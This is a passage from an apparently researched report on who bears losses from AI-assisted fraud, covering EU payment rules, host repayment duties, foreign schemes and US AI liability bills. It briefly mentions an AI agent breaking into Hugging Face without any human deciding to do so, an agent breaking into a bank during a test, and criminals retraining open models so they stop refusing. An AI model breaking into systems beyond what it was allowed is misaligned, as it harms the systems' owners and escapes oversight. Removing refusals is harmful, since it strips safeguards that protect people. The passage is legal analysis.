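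The ruling is narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as saying they did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including tort claims. In comments on the same post, Eric Goldman says the decision invites courts to examine exactly what an agent's provider does. A provider that does too much could itself be the one accessing the website, but nobody yet knows how much is too much.

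Suppose the thief gives Ana's stolen password to an agent in his browser and tells it to empty her bank account. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the thief, not the agent's maker, accesses the bank's computers. The maker's position is less certain if the agent runs on the maker's servers, because those servers then contact the bank directly. Even then, a prosecutor would have to show that someone at the company intended the unauthorised access.

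That requirement also helps explain why prosecutors may not charge OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which involved no customer. In a post in Techdirt's *Negligence stories*, Mike Masnick reports a general view that CFAA charges are unlikely, partly because no human decided to break in. He contrasts this with the case of Robert Morris, whom a jury convicted over a self-spreading program that disabled part of the early internet. Morris wrote and released the program himself, though he did not mean it to do so much damage.

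## Who refunds the victim, and can the bank recover the money from the platform?

Ana can ask her bank to refund the €7,000 while regulators decide whether to act. Under EU law, she should normally receive the money by the end of the next business day. The bank is often the first to pay because it must refund certain payments even if it did nothing wrong, and because victims already know which bank to ask.

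Today the bank usually bears that loss. As of early December 2026, an EU regulation awaiting a final vote would let the bank recover the money from a host that knew about a scam page and failed to remove it promptly. The rule could apply to a chatbot's share pages, but it covers only two kinds of payment fraud.

### Payments by the thief and payments by the victim

The thief transferred Ana's €7,000 himself, without her consent, so the payment was unauthorised. If he had tricked her into sending the money, the payment would normally count as authorised.

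Under the EU's 2015 payment services directive, the bank must immediately refund an unauthorised payment if the customer reports it without undue delay. If the thief used stolen login details, the bank can make her bear up to €50 of the loss, unless she could not have noticed the theft beforehand, as is usual with hidden malware. She bears the whole loss only if she took part in the fraud or if she intentionally or through gross negligence failed to protect her login details.

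The directive gives no general right to a refund for an authorised payment. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before sending a euro transfer. This helps if the names differ, but many criminals use accounts in the names of real people they have paid or deceived.

Authorised and unauthorised payments can be hard to tell apart. A customer may enter a code in her banking app because a caller tells her it will cancel a suspicious payment, when the code actually approves a payment. The bank has to prove that she authorised the payment, and a correct code does not necessarily prove it.

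### Refund first, argue later

Banks have often refused refunds by accusing the customer of gross negligence. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026), a press release on case C-70/25, describes a typical dispute. A woman in Poland was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to confirm the sale. The link led to a copy of her bank's website, where she entered her login details, and the thief transferred about €700. She told her bank the next day, but it refused to refund her because it thought she had been grossly negligent.

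On 15 October 2026 the court ruled that a bank cannot refuse an immediate refund for that reason. It can refuse one only if it reasonably suspects the customer herself of fraud and reports its grounds to the national authority. After paying, the bank can try to recover the money from the customer, but it must prove that her gross negligence or intent caused the loss.

The ruling matters mainly because it makes the bank sue instead of the customer. A customer who has lost €700 may well give up if she has to take a bank to court. Ana's bank might consider it grossly negligent to run an unknown command from a web page, but it would have to refund the €7,000 first and then persuade a judge.

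This advantage may not last, because Article 56 of the new regulation lets a bank hold back the refund while it investigates if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect gross negligence. The bank must give the customer its grounds in writing and, within 15 business days, either pay or justify its refusal. The burden of proof stays with the bank, but a customer who disagrees with a refusal will again have to start the complaint or lawsuit.

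### When the new rules will apply

The Payment Services Regulation was not yet law on 5 December 2026. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. The European Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 1 December, and the final vote was due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The committee's chair said in May that she would recommend accepting the Council's position unamended, so late changes look unlikely.

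The regulation enters into force 20 days after its official publication and applies 21 months after that. If the EU published it on 15 January 2027, most of it would apply from 4 November 2028. Until then, banks must follow the 2015 directive and the October ruling.

The detailed wording is in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the final compromise text of 17 April. The article numbers may change in the published law.

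### When a host must repay the bank

Article 78(1a) of the compromise text gives a bank a claim against a host if four conditions hold:

- The host stored illegal content.
- It did not meet the DSA's conditions on knowledge and prompt removal.
- The content "gives rise to" a fraudulent payment.
- The bank bore the loss under the rules on unauthorised payments or on impersonation of the bank.

Summaries of the deal differ on who is covered. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* mentions "online platforms", while PwC Legal lists hosting service providers among the businesses affected. The compromise text supports the broader reading, because Article 78(1a) applies to any hosting provider as the DSA defines it. A small web host could therefore owe a bank money, just as Facebook could, and a chatbot company could not avoid the rule by arguing that its sharing feature is too minor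 to make it an online platform.

The claim covers only two kinds of payment. The first is unauthorised payments like Ana's. The second is payments that a consumer approved because someone posed as the consumer's own bank, using communication channels "attributed to" that bank. Article 59 will require banks to refund these payments in full if the consumer promptly tells the bank and reports the fraud to the police. The bank can refuse if it proves fraud or gross negligence by the consumer.

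Article 59 gives no refund to people who pay a fake shop, a false investment adviser or someone posing as a relative in trouble, so the bank has no refund to recover from a hosting platform. The article therefore leaves out much of the fraud in which AI tools are useful, including the cases involving dating apps and the fake investment ads that used Andrew Forrest's face.

Parliament's summary describes a platform that someone has "informed" about fraudulent content. A notice is the most obvious way to give a host that knowledge, but Article 78(1a) does not require the bank making the claim to have sent one. A researcher's report or the host's own investigation could be enough. Banks will also have to report fraudulent content to a host without undue delay when a payment fraud starts on its service. The first victim's bank will therefore often bear its own loss, while its report helps the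 next bank show that the host knew about the content.

The causal link is less clear. "Gives rise to" should cover a page that tells someone to install malware, even if the thief waits a week before using the stolen password. But in Ana's case, one company hosted the page and another the malware file. If both had ignored reports, each could owe the bank the €7,000, and Article 78(1a) has no rule for dividing it between them. Timing could also cause disputes. A host that receives a report on Friday should not have to cover the loss of someone who saw the page on Thursday, because the host still met the DSA's conditions then.

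Hosts have a more basic argument, because losing the DSA's exemption does not by itself make them liable. A recital to the new regulation refers to hosts that lose the exemption and "become liable" for content, and another says banks should bring claims against intermediaries under national law. A host could therefore argue that the bank must prove a separate national claim, which would be difficult in Germany if the host had only been careless.

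The bank has the better argument. Article 78(1a) states that the host "shall compensate" the bank and mentions no further condition, and a recital cannot override an article. If courts agree, a German bank could recover money from a careless host even when its customer could not have recovered it herself.

### Does an AI share page qualify?

The rule fits well when a fraudster writes a page and publishes it through a chatbot's sharing feature, because the company is then an ordinary host.

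Under Article 78(1a), the bank's claim could be weaker if the company's own model wrote the page than if a user had written it. A host has to pay if it fails the conditions in points (a) and (b) of the DSA's Article 6(1), which concern what it knew and how quickly it acted. A company that writes the content can lose the DSA exemption for a different reason, because a user did not provide the information. If nobody had reported the page, the company could argue that it still met the two conditions that matter for repayment. The bank would reply that an active role gives a company knowledge or control. A court might accept that argument, but if it did not, the bank would have to rely on national law.

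A fake shop that appears in a chatbot's private answer almost certainly falls outside the rule, because the answer isn't something a user gave the company to store. A customer who pays the shop has no right to a refund under Article 59 anyway.

When a fraudster impersonates a bank, the victim's right to a refund depends partly on the page's design. A recital extends that right to fraudulent versions of a bank's website that "mirror the contents" of the real one. A copy of a bank's login page should qualify, even at a chatbot's web address. A plain page that only told customers to call the "security department" at a number the bank had never used is less certain to qualify, because the fraudster would be posing as the bank but perhaps not through a channel attributed to the bank.

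### Ana's €7,000 and Marek's €20,000

Suppose the new regulation already applies and, as before, a researcher reports the malicious page on Friday but the chatbot company leaves it online. Ana opens the page on Tuesday, and the thief transfers €7,000 the next morning. She tells her bank that afternoon.

If the bank has no good reason to suspect the victim, it must refund the €7,000 by Thursday evening. It can then claim that amount from the chatbot company, which had several days to check the report. If the researcher had never reported the page and the company had not otherwise known about it, the bank would bear the loss.

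The bank might instead investigate Ana for gross negligence. The recitals define this as a significant degree of carelessness and give the example of keeping login details openly beside a payment card. How new and complex the fraud was is also relevant under the recitals. An official-looking guide on a chatbot's real domain should count in her favour. If the bank nevertheless proved gross negligence, Ana would bear the €7,000 loss. The bank would then have no refund to recover, so the chatbot company would owe nothing under Article 78(1a), even though it had ignored the report.

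Marek, another invented customer, opens a shared page that copies his bank's website. It warns him that criminals are emptying his account and tells him to move his savings to a "safe" one. He sends €20,000. His bank had reported the page three days earlier.

Under the 2015 directive, Marek would probably lose the €20,000, because he approved the transfer. Under the new regulation, he would report the fraud to his bank and the police, and the bank would have 15 business days to refund him or justify a refusal. After refunding him, the bank could claim the €20,000 from the chatbot company.

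The table shows who ends up with each loss, assuming that neither customer was grossly negligent and leaving aside claims under other laws.

| Loss | Under the 2015 directive | New rules, host did not know of the page | New rules, host left a reported page up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's €7,000 transfer | Her bank | Her bank | The chatbot company |
| Ana's €3,000 in cryptocurrency | Ana | Ana | Ana |
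| Marek's €20,000, sent to a fake bank | Marek | His bank | The chatbot company |
| Marek's €20,000, sent to a fake investment adviser | Marek | Marek | Marek |

Ana bears the cryptocurrency loss in every column because no bank handled that transfer.

Marek could be €20,000 better or worse off depending on whom the fraudster impersonates, even if he is equally careful in both cases. Lawmakers limited refunds because of the cost and the danger that customers would become less vigilant if banks refunded every scam. That doesn't explain very well why the rules treat a fake bank differently from a fake police officer. A better reason is that banks can do more to protect their own phone numbers, websites and apps than those of the police. EU countries may give customers more generous refund rights.

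### Checks on financial advertisers

Article 59b also requires very large online platforms and search engines to act before anyone reports a fraud. They must ask everyone who advertises a regulated financial service for an authorisation or registration number, or other proof that the advertiser is licensed or acts for a licensed firm. They must then make their best efforts to check that information, for example against public registers, if automated tools can do this proportionately. An advertiser that provides none of this proof cannot run the ad.

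The duty covers banking, credit, insurance, pensions, payments and investments, including cryptoassets. It should make fake investment ads like those in *Forrest* and *Bouck* harder to run in the EU. It will also apply to ChatGPT's ads for these services, at least if ChatGPT's designation as a very large online search engine (VLOSE) covers those ads.

Unless the platform also confirms who is using a firm's number, the check won't stop a criminal who copies the number or takes over the firm's advertising account. The advertiser alone remains responsible for the accuracy of the information it provides. Ana's ad would have run without this check, because a chatbot app is not a financial service.

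A platform that breaks Article 59b does not automatically have to repay the bank. If a platform ran an investment ad without asking the advertiser for a licence, a regulator could act, but a victim who had approved the payment would still not be entitled to a refund under Article 59.

### How other countries divide the loss

US law makes much the same distinction as the 2015 directive. A customer who promptly reports an unauthorised electronic transfer usually bears at most $50 of the loss, even if she was careless. Federal law gives her no comparable right if a fraudster tricks her into sending the money herself.

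The United Kingdom has gone further than the EU on refunds. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse people who were tricked into sending money between UK accounts through the main domestic bank-transfer systems, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, and the scheme does not require platforms to contribute. The firms can deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, but they can do neither if the customer's vulnerability made her less able to protect herself. The scheme applies whether the fraudster posed as a bank, a shop or a lover, so Marek would have a good claim in both of his cases if they had happened in the UK.

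Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect in December 2024, decides who pays by who broke a duty. It covers phishing scams in which criminals impersonate a legitimate organisation, obtain someone's login details and make unauthorised payments. The bank bears the full loss if it failed in one of its listed duties, such as sending transaction alerts. If the bank complied but a telecoms company failed in its duties on text messages, the telecoms company pays. If both complied, the customer bears the loss. The framework places no duties on platforms and excludes malware scams, so it would not help Ana.

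Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, passed in 2025, comes closest to making platforms directly liable to victims. It requires companies in sectors that the government designates to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. The government chose banks, telecoms companies and certain digital platforms, including social media and paid search advertising, as the first candidates for designation. Victims can seek compensation from any regulated company that breached its duties, through a complaints scheme or in court. They get no automatic refund, so they may wait much longer than British victims, but their claims do not depend on whether they authorised the payment.

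Of these schemes, only the Australian one and the new EU regulation can make a platform share the loss. In the EU, the platform pays the bank, which helps only victims who have a right to a refund. The Australian system covers more kinds of scam, but the victim must show what each company did wrong.

### Should platforms share the bill?

The European Parliament pushed hardest for platforms to pay. According to Mondaq, the Council's June 2025 negotiating position greatly reduced the duties and liability that Parliament wanted to impose on platforms. René Repasi, Parliament's lead negotiator on the regulation, called the eventual compromise "a win for the Parliament".

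Technology companies object that the DSA already regulates how hosts handle illegal content, with fines for those that fail to comply. Defenders of the new rule can answer that it reuses the DSA's test for when a host is protected, and that a recital rules out any general duty to monitor. This answers the complaint about duplicate rules well but understates the change. A host that responds slowly to a fraudulent page already loses a defence under the DSA, and under the new regulation it may also owe money to every bank whose customers were deceived through that page.

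That could encourage hosts to delete anything a report calls fraudulent. A chatbot company that earns nothing from a shared chat has little reason to risk a €20,000 claim to keep it online. Everyone should want a copied bank page deleted quickly, but a mistaken report could also lead a host to delete an installation guide whose commands are unfamiliar but harmless, and its author would lose legitimate work.

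Banks that can recover some of their refunds from platforms still have a financial reason to stop suspicious payments, although platforms also argue that these banks will make less effort to do so. Suppose a fake bank page deceives ten customers out of €20,000 each, seven before the host should have removed it and three afterwards. The banks refund €200,000 and can recover at most €60,000 from the host. They still lose at least €140,000, plus the cost of suing the host.

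The regulation also requires a bank to refund a customer if the bank failed to monitor a payment for signs of fraud, or if it had objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud and let the payment through. The bank's right to recover refunds from a host does not cover these refunds, so the bank bears the loss.

But a single payment could fit both rules. Marek's bank might owe him a refund both because the fraudster posed as the bank and because the bank ignored an obvious warning sign. The bank would prefer to refund him on the first ground and claim the money from the chatbot company. The compromise text does not clearly prevent this, and it provides no way to split the €20,000 between a bank and a host that both failed.

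Banks and consumer groups reply that many frauds begin online, where a bank cannot see them. According to UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, about 70% of the cases in which people were tricked into sending money in 2024 started online, but these accounted for only about 29% of the losses. The figures support making platforms contribute, but not making them cover all the losses, because frauds that start with a phone call tend to cost each victim more.

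Making a host pay is most justified when it ignored an accurate report, because removing one page would have been cheaper than having several banks refund the page's victims. It is less justified when the bank was also at fault. Australia's law handles shared fault better because it lets a court divide the loss according to each company's responsibility, but working out those shares will make lawsuits longer and more expensive.

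## Should the law shield AI companies from liability for their users' crimes?

AI companies rarely have to pay for their customers' frauds today. Some American politicians want to write that protection into law, while others want to make the companies easier to sue.

A legislature could give AI companies broad immunity, or immunity only if they take certain precautions. It could instead make them pay only when they were negligent, or regardless of fault, which is strict liability. For features a company hosts, such as share pages, negligence looks like the best of the four, because the company must take worthwhile precautions but does not have to pay for frauds it could not reasonably have stopped. The case for any liability is much weaker when a criminal runs a model on his own computer.

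### Who can prevent the fraud most cheaply?

The threat of a lawsuit does not deter a fraudster no court can reach. Lawmakers can leave the loss with the victim or move it to a business that could have prevented the fraud. The standard economic answer, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave in 1970, is to put the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply.

For a malicious share page, the party best able to prevent the fraud is probably the chatbot company, because it can scan every page before publishing it, while Ana cannot tell what the command does. For a sudden €7,000 transfer to a new account, it may be the bank. If a criminal clones a grandson's voice on his own computer, the easiest precaution may be for the grandmother to hang up and call the grandson back. Making the AI company pay in all three cases would often leave out whoever could best have prevented the fraud.

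Liability can also lead companies to delete lawful pages, as the EU's planned repayment rule might. This harms the people who write and read those pages, who are unlikely to appear in any lawsuit.

### Broad immunity

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework of AI laws that it wants Congress to pass. Under one of its recommendations, states could not make developers answer for "third parties' unlawful use of their models", as quoted by Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*

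The White House proposed limiting state penalties for what third parties do with a model, according to the law firm Proskauer. Unlike Section 230, this shield might not depend on who wrote the words. If a fraudster asked for a fake installation guide and the model wrote every sentence, the company could still argue that the crime was the user's.

The case for immunity rests on how general these tools are. A developer usually cannot tell whether someone asking for a beginner's guide is honest, and far more of the people who ask are honest than dishonest. Tran notes that companies are generally not liable for what other people do with legally marketed products. The White House also argues that differing state rules would make American companies less competitive.

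The main weakness of broad immunity is that it protects a company even when it failed to take an inexpensive precaution that nobody else could have taken. Companies have reasons to act besides liability. Anthropic banned the accounts that Trend Micro reported, although no court had ordered it to. But a company's reputation suffers less when victims never learn whose tool the fraudster used.

The boundary of the shield is also unclear. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* reports that the White House would preserve general state laws against fraud. A state could use such a law to sue an AI company over unscreened share pages, citing the *Neovi* ruling on unverified cheques. The state would say it was enforcing a general law, while the company would say the state was penalising it for its customers' crimes.

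Tran expects the same dispute over state laws on product design. A narrow duty, such as California's requirement that companion chatbots have crisis-prevention protocols, would probably survive. A duty to keep monitoring users and adapting safeguards would be easier to challenge as a disguised form of liability for users' conduct. That would be bad for fraud prevention, because a fixed check loses much of its value once fraudsters learn to avoid it.

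### Immunity in return for precautions

With a conditional shield, a company knows in advance what it has to do, and no jury can decide after a fraud that it should have done something else. The EU's hosting exemption works roughly this way. Hosts keep the exemption only if they remove illegal content promptly once they know about it, and removing that content directly reduces the harm.

The conditions in the American bills have much less to do with fraud. The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers when an AI product makes an error while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it for a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card (a technical description of the product) and the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, and tell professionals about its known limitations. The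 developer would also have to update these documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a serious new way the product fails. It would lose the immunity if it engaged in reckless or wilful misconduct.

A fraudster who publishes a fake installer is not a professional serving a client, so the RISE Act would not protect the chatbot company from Ana's claim. But if a licensed financial adviser relied on a chatbot that described a fake fund as real, the developer might be immune from the client's claim, even though the documents it had published did nothing to stop the fraud.

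The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a comparable state bill, would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms" if they did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. The protocol must cover how the developer judges whether a model poses a critical risk and what it does to reduce foreseeable harms. A developer can also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements. The bill is aimed at catastrophes, so it would not affect a claim for a stolen €7,000.

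Even a well-chosen condition can become outdated. If a 2024 law had required hosts to block links to known malware, a company could have complied while publishing pages that asked readers to paste in a command. A regulator could update the conditions faster than a legislature, but probably not as fast as fraudsters change their methods.

### Liability for negligence

Under a negligence rule, a court asks whether the company failed to take a precaution whose benefits outweighed its burdens. The answer can change as fraud changes, so a safeguard that seemed excessive before Kaspersky's 2025 warning might be reasonable a year later. But a company may not know what was reasonable until after a long lawsuit, and a judge who has just heard about one victim may undervalue the legitimate pages that a check would have blocked.

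The leading proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), sets separate liability rules for developers and deployers. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, people could sue a developer that designed its product carelessly, gave too little warning of its dangers, broke an explicit promise about it, or sold a product that was already dangerous. The last ground is a form of strict liability, so the bill combines two of the four rules.

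The AI LEAD Act could apply to fraud by users, because it covers financial injury and so avoids the usual limits on claims for stolen money. Ana would still have to prove that the sharing feature was defective and that the defect caused her loss. The company would probably also invoke Section 230 if the fraudster had written the page.

The act's definitions don't fit her case well. The Senate Judiciary Committee explains that a deployer is anyone who uses or operates an AI product, for themselves or for others. This would make both the fraudster and the chatbot company deployers, and the company a developer as well. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg adds that a deployer who misuses a product can be liable but can ask to leave the case if the developer is available and able to pay. That makes sense for a small business that bought a faulty chatbot. It makes less sense for a fraudster, although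 few fraudsters would come to court to request it.

The act would also apply to suits filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. An American victim of the 2026 share-link campaigns could therefore sue under it, within its four-year time limit. Barnes & Thornburg warns that this raises questions of fairness and due process. The objection has some merit, since companies cannot go back and redesign a feature.

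Some narrower bills spell out duties against fraud. One would require platforms to verify advertisers, detect fraudulent ads and accept reports from users, according to the law firm Steptoe's tracker of federal bills (2026). These duties address the way most victims encounter scams more directly than anything in the large AI safety bills. Steptoe also lists the AI Fraud Accountability Act, which would prohibit certain kinds of digital impersonation.

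### Taking AI out of Section 230

Congress could also remove the immunity and let existing law determine liability. In 2023 Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny Section 230 protection when a claim involves a service's use or provision of generative AI. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

That bill was worded so broadly that it could have removed protection from a company that used AI only to look for scams, which would have discouraged a useful precaution. An exclusion limited to text that the company's own model generated would avoid this problem and would largely confirm Judge Seeborg's reasoning in *Bouck*.

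Senator Marsha Blackburn went further in March 2026 with a draft bill, the Trump America AI Act, that would repeal Section 230 entirely after two years, according to Barnes & Thornburg. Victims could then sue a host over a page that a fraudster had written alone. Repeal would expose companies to many more lawsuits, but victims would still have difficulty proving negligence or aiding and abetting.

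### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a court doesn't have to judge the company's safeguards. The company pays for the harm regardless, so it has a reason to find any precautions that cost less than the fraud they prevent, including some a judge might not think of. Strict liability also compensates victims when the criminal cannot. In *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, the law professor Weil (2024) argues that the creators of the most advanced models should be strictly liable for the harms those models cause.

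The argument for holding an AI developer liable is strongest when its model does something nobody asked it to do, because the developer made the thing that went wrong and there may be no criminal to blame. In a fraud, a person chose the victim and the lie, and a search engine and a bank may also have had a chance to stop him. If the chatbot company had to pay for all the losses, the search engine and the bank would have less reason to help prevent fraud.

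Supporters of strict liability seem to recognise this, because most of their proposals leave out ordinary fraud. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The bill would cover an agent that broke into a bank during a test. It probably would not cover a chatbot that wrote a fake guide on request, although a victim could argue that the developer never intended the model to help a thief. The sponsors were still seeking advice on the text when they published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

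Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act also concerns harm by AI agents and would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has written a bill for states to copy that would impose strict liability only for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or "absence of human control", so the bill could cover a catastrophe that someone deliberately used a model to cause.

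On 8 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed a law allowing criminal penalties for companies with "practical control" over a chatbot's design, training, deployment and safety settings. WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) lists large fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and suspension of a company's activity in the state.

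News reports describe the scope of this proposal differently. *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026) refers to chatbots that engage in criminal activity, while *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (FOX 35 Orlando, 2026) refers to products that people use to facilitate crimes. A law matching the second description would cover nearly every scam in which a chatbot wrote an email. If the law required no proof of what the company knew, it would be far harsher than the existing criminal law on helping fraudsters.

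### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Federal bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, but their sponsors can reintroduce them.

| Proposal | Latest known status | Does it reach fraud by users? |
|---|---|---|
| White House shield | Recommendation to Congress | Yes, by protecting developers from state liability |
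| RISE Act | Introduced June 2025, with no cosponsors or further action listed by AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) | Only where a professional relied on an AI error |
| Illinois SB 3444 | In the state legislature since February 2026 | Only in a catastrophe |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced September 2025, with two more senators joining in March 2026 | Yes, if a defect caused the loss |
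| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, by removing Section 230 |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Probably not, since it covers a model's unintended actions |
| CLAIM Act | Draft | Unclear, since it covers harm by AI agents |
| Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill | Template for states | Only in a catastrophe |
| Florida's criminal penalties | Attorney general's proposal | Depends on the wording |

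The White House liability shield seems to have lost support. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills on advanced AI in Congress, including the SAFE AI Act, and none would override stronger state laws.

### Is a €2 million check worth it?

The four rules give a company different reasons to act, as an example with invented numbers shows. Fraudulent share pages cost a chatbot's users €10 million a year. A check would cost the company €2 million a year to run, prevent €5 million of that fraud and block lawful pages worth €1 million to their authors and readers. Society would gain €2 million a year (5 − 2 − 1 = 2).

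The check is worthwhile only if it prevents at least €3 million of fraud, the sum of its running cost and the value of the lost pages. The table shows whether the company would adopt the check, assuming that victims always claim what they are owed, courts know the true figures, and the company loses nothing when it blocks an honest page. In the conditional column, the company is immune if it runs the check and strictly liable otherwise.

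| Fraud prevented | Effect on society | Broad immunity | Conditional immunity | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €5 million | Gain of €2 million | No check | Check | Check | Check |
| €2.5 million | Loss of €0.5 million | No check | Check | No check | Check |
| €1.5 million | Loss of €1.5 million | No check | Check | No check | No check |

Only negligence gives the right result in every row. Strict liability gives the wrong result in the second row, because the company spends €2 million on the check to save €2.5 million in compensation and ignores the €1 million that its honest users lose. Conditional immunity gives the wrong result in the last two rows, because the company will spend €2 million on the check to escape €10 million of liability even if the check does little good.

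This result depends heavily on courts knowing the figures. A judge who overlooked the blocked pages would find the company negligent in the second row, and the outcome would match that under strict liability. The rules also differ in who bears the remaining losses. If the check prevents €5 million of fraud, victims and their banks bear the other €5 million under negligence, but the company bears it under strict liability.

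Few fraud victims sue, which weakens the company's incentive to prevent fraud. If victims recover only one euro in five, the €2 million check that prevents €5 million of fraud saves the company only €1 million in compensation, so it would not pay for the check under either negligence or strict liability. Regulators' fines could make up the difference, as could claims by banks, which combine many small losses. The EU's planned repayment rule would help banks bring those claims.

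Fraud can also move elsewhere. If half of the €5 million shifted to another host, the check would prevent only €2.5 million and would do more harm than good. A court that looked only at one company's records would not see this. A duty on all large hosts would reduce the problem, though some fraudsters would still find a small host that ignored it.

### Do open-weight models defeat liability?

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download the model and run it privately. Critics of developer liability argue that it cannot work for these open-weight models because the developer cannot see what people do with them or take them back.

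After releasing a model's weights, the developer cannot scan users' prompts, close their accounts or delete their copies. A criminal can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests. The developer could not comply with a rule that punished it for failing to monitor private copies.

But the developer still decides what to release, and if it cannot fix a mistake later, it arguably has more reason to be careful beforehand. The Future of Life Institute relies on this idea in its strict liability bill. The bill would make a developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from an open-weight model, or any model derived from it, for five years after release. The institute's separate product liability bill would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Removing a model's refusals is a well-known practice,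 so a developer could hardly call it unforeseeable.

Whether liability would reduce fraud depends on what the model produces. Writing a convincing scam email takes much the same ability as writing any convincing email, so a developer could not remove the first without losing the second. A developer of voice-cloning software has more options. It could release a program that speaks only in preset voices, or build in a mark that software can detect. Even then, criminals could keep using older programs, or choose one from a foreign developer or a hobbyist with no money to pay a judgment.

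Florida's test of "practical control" could lead to a different result. An open-weight developer controls the design and training but not the deployment. If the law required control over all four matters on Uthmeier's list, companies could avoid liability by publishing the weights. They might then have a reason to release models openly when hosting them would be safer.

None of this weakens the case for liability over hosted features. A fraudster can write his page with a private model, but he cannot publish it at a genuine claude.ai address without using Anthropic's service. Anthropic can scan that page, hold it for review and take it down, whichever model wrote it. An advertising platform can likewise check an ad before selling the space. If liability pushed fraudsters off these services, they might keep their text, but they would lose the trusted address and the paid audience.

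The dating apps fall between the two situations. The studio ran its own product, but its conversations passed through Claude, so Anthropic could detect the personas and cut off access. If the studio had run an open-weight model on its own servers, the model's developer could have done neither. A victim would then have had to seek redress from the app store that distributed the apps or the payment company that took her money.
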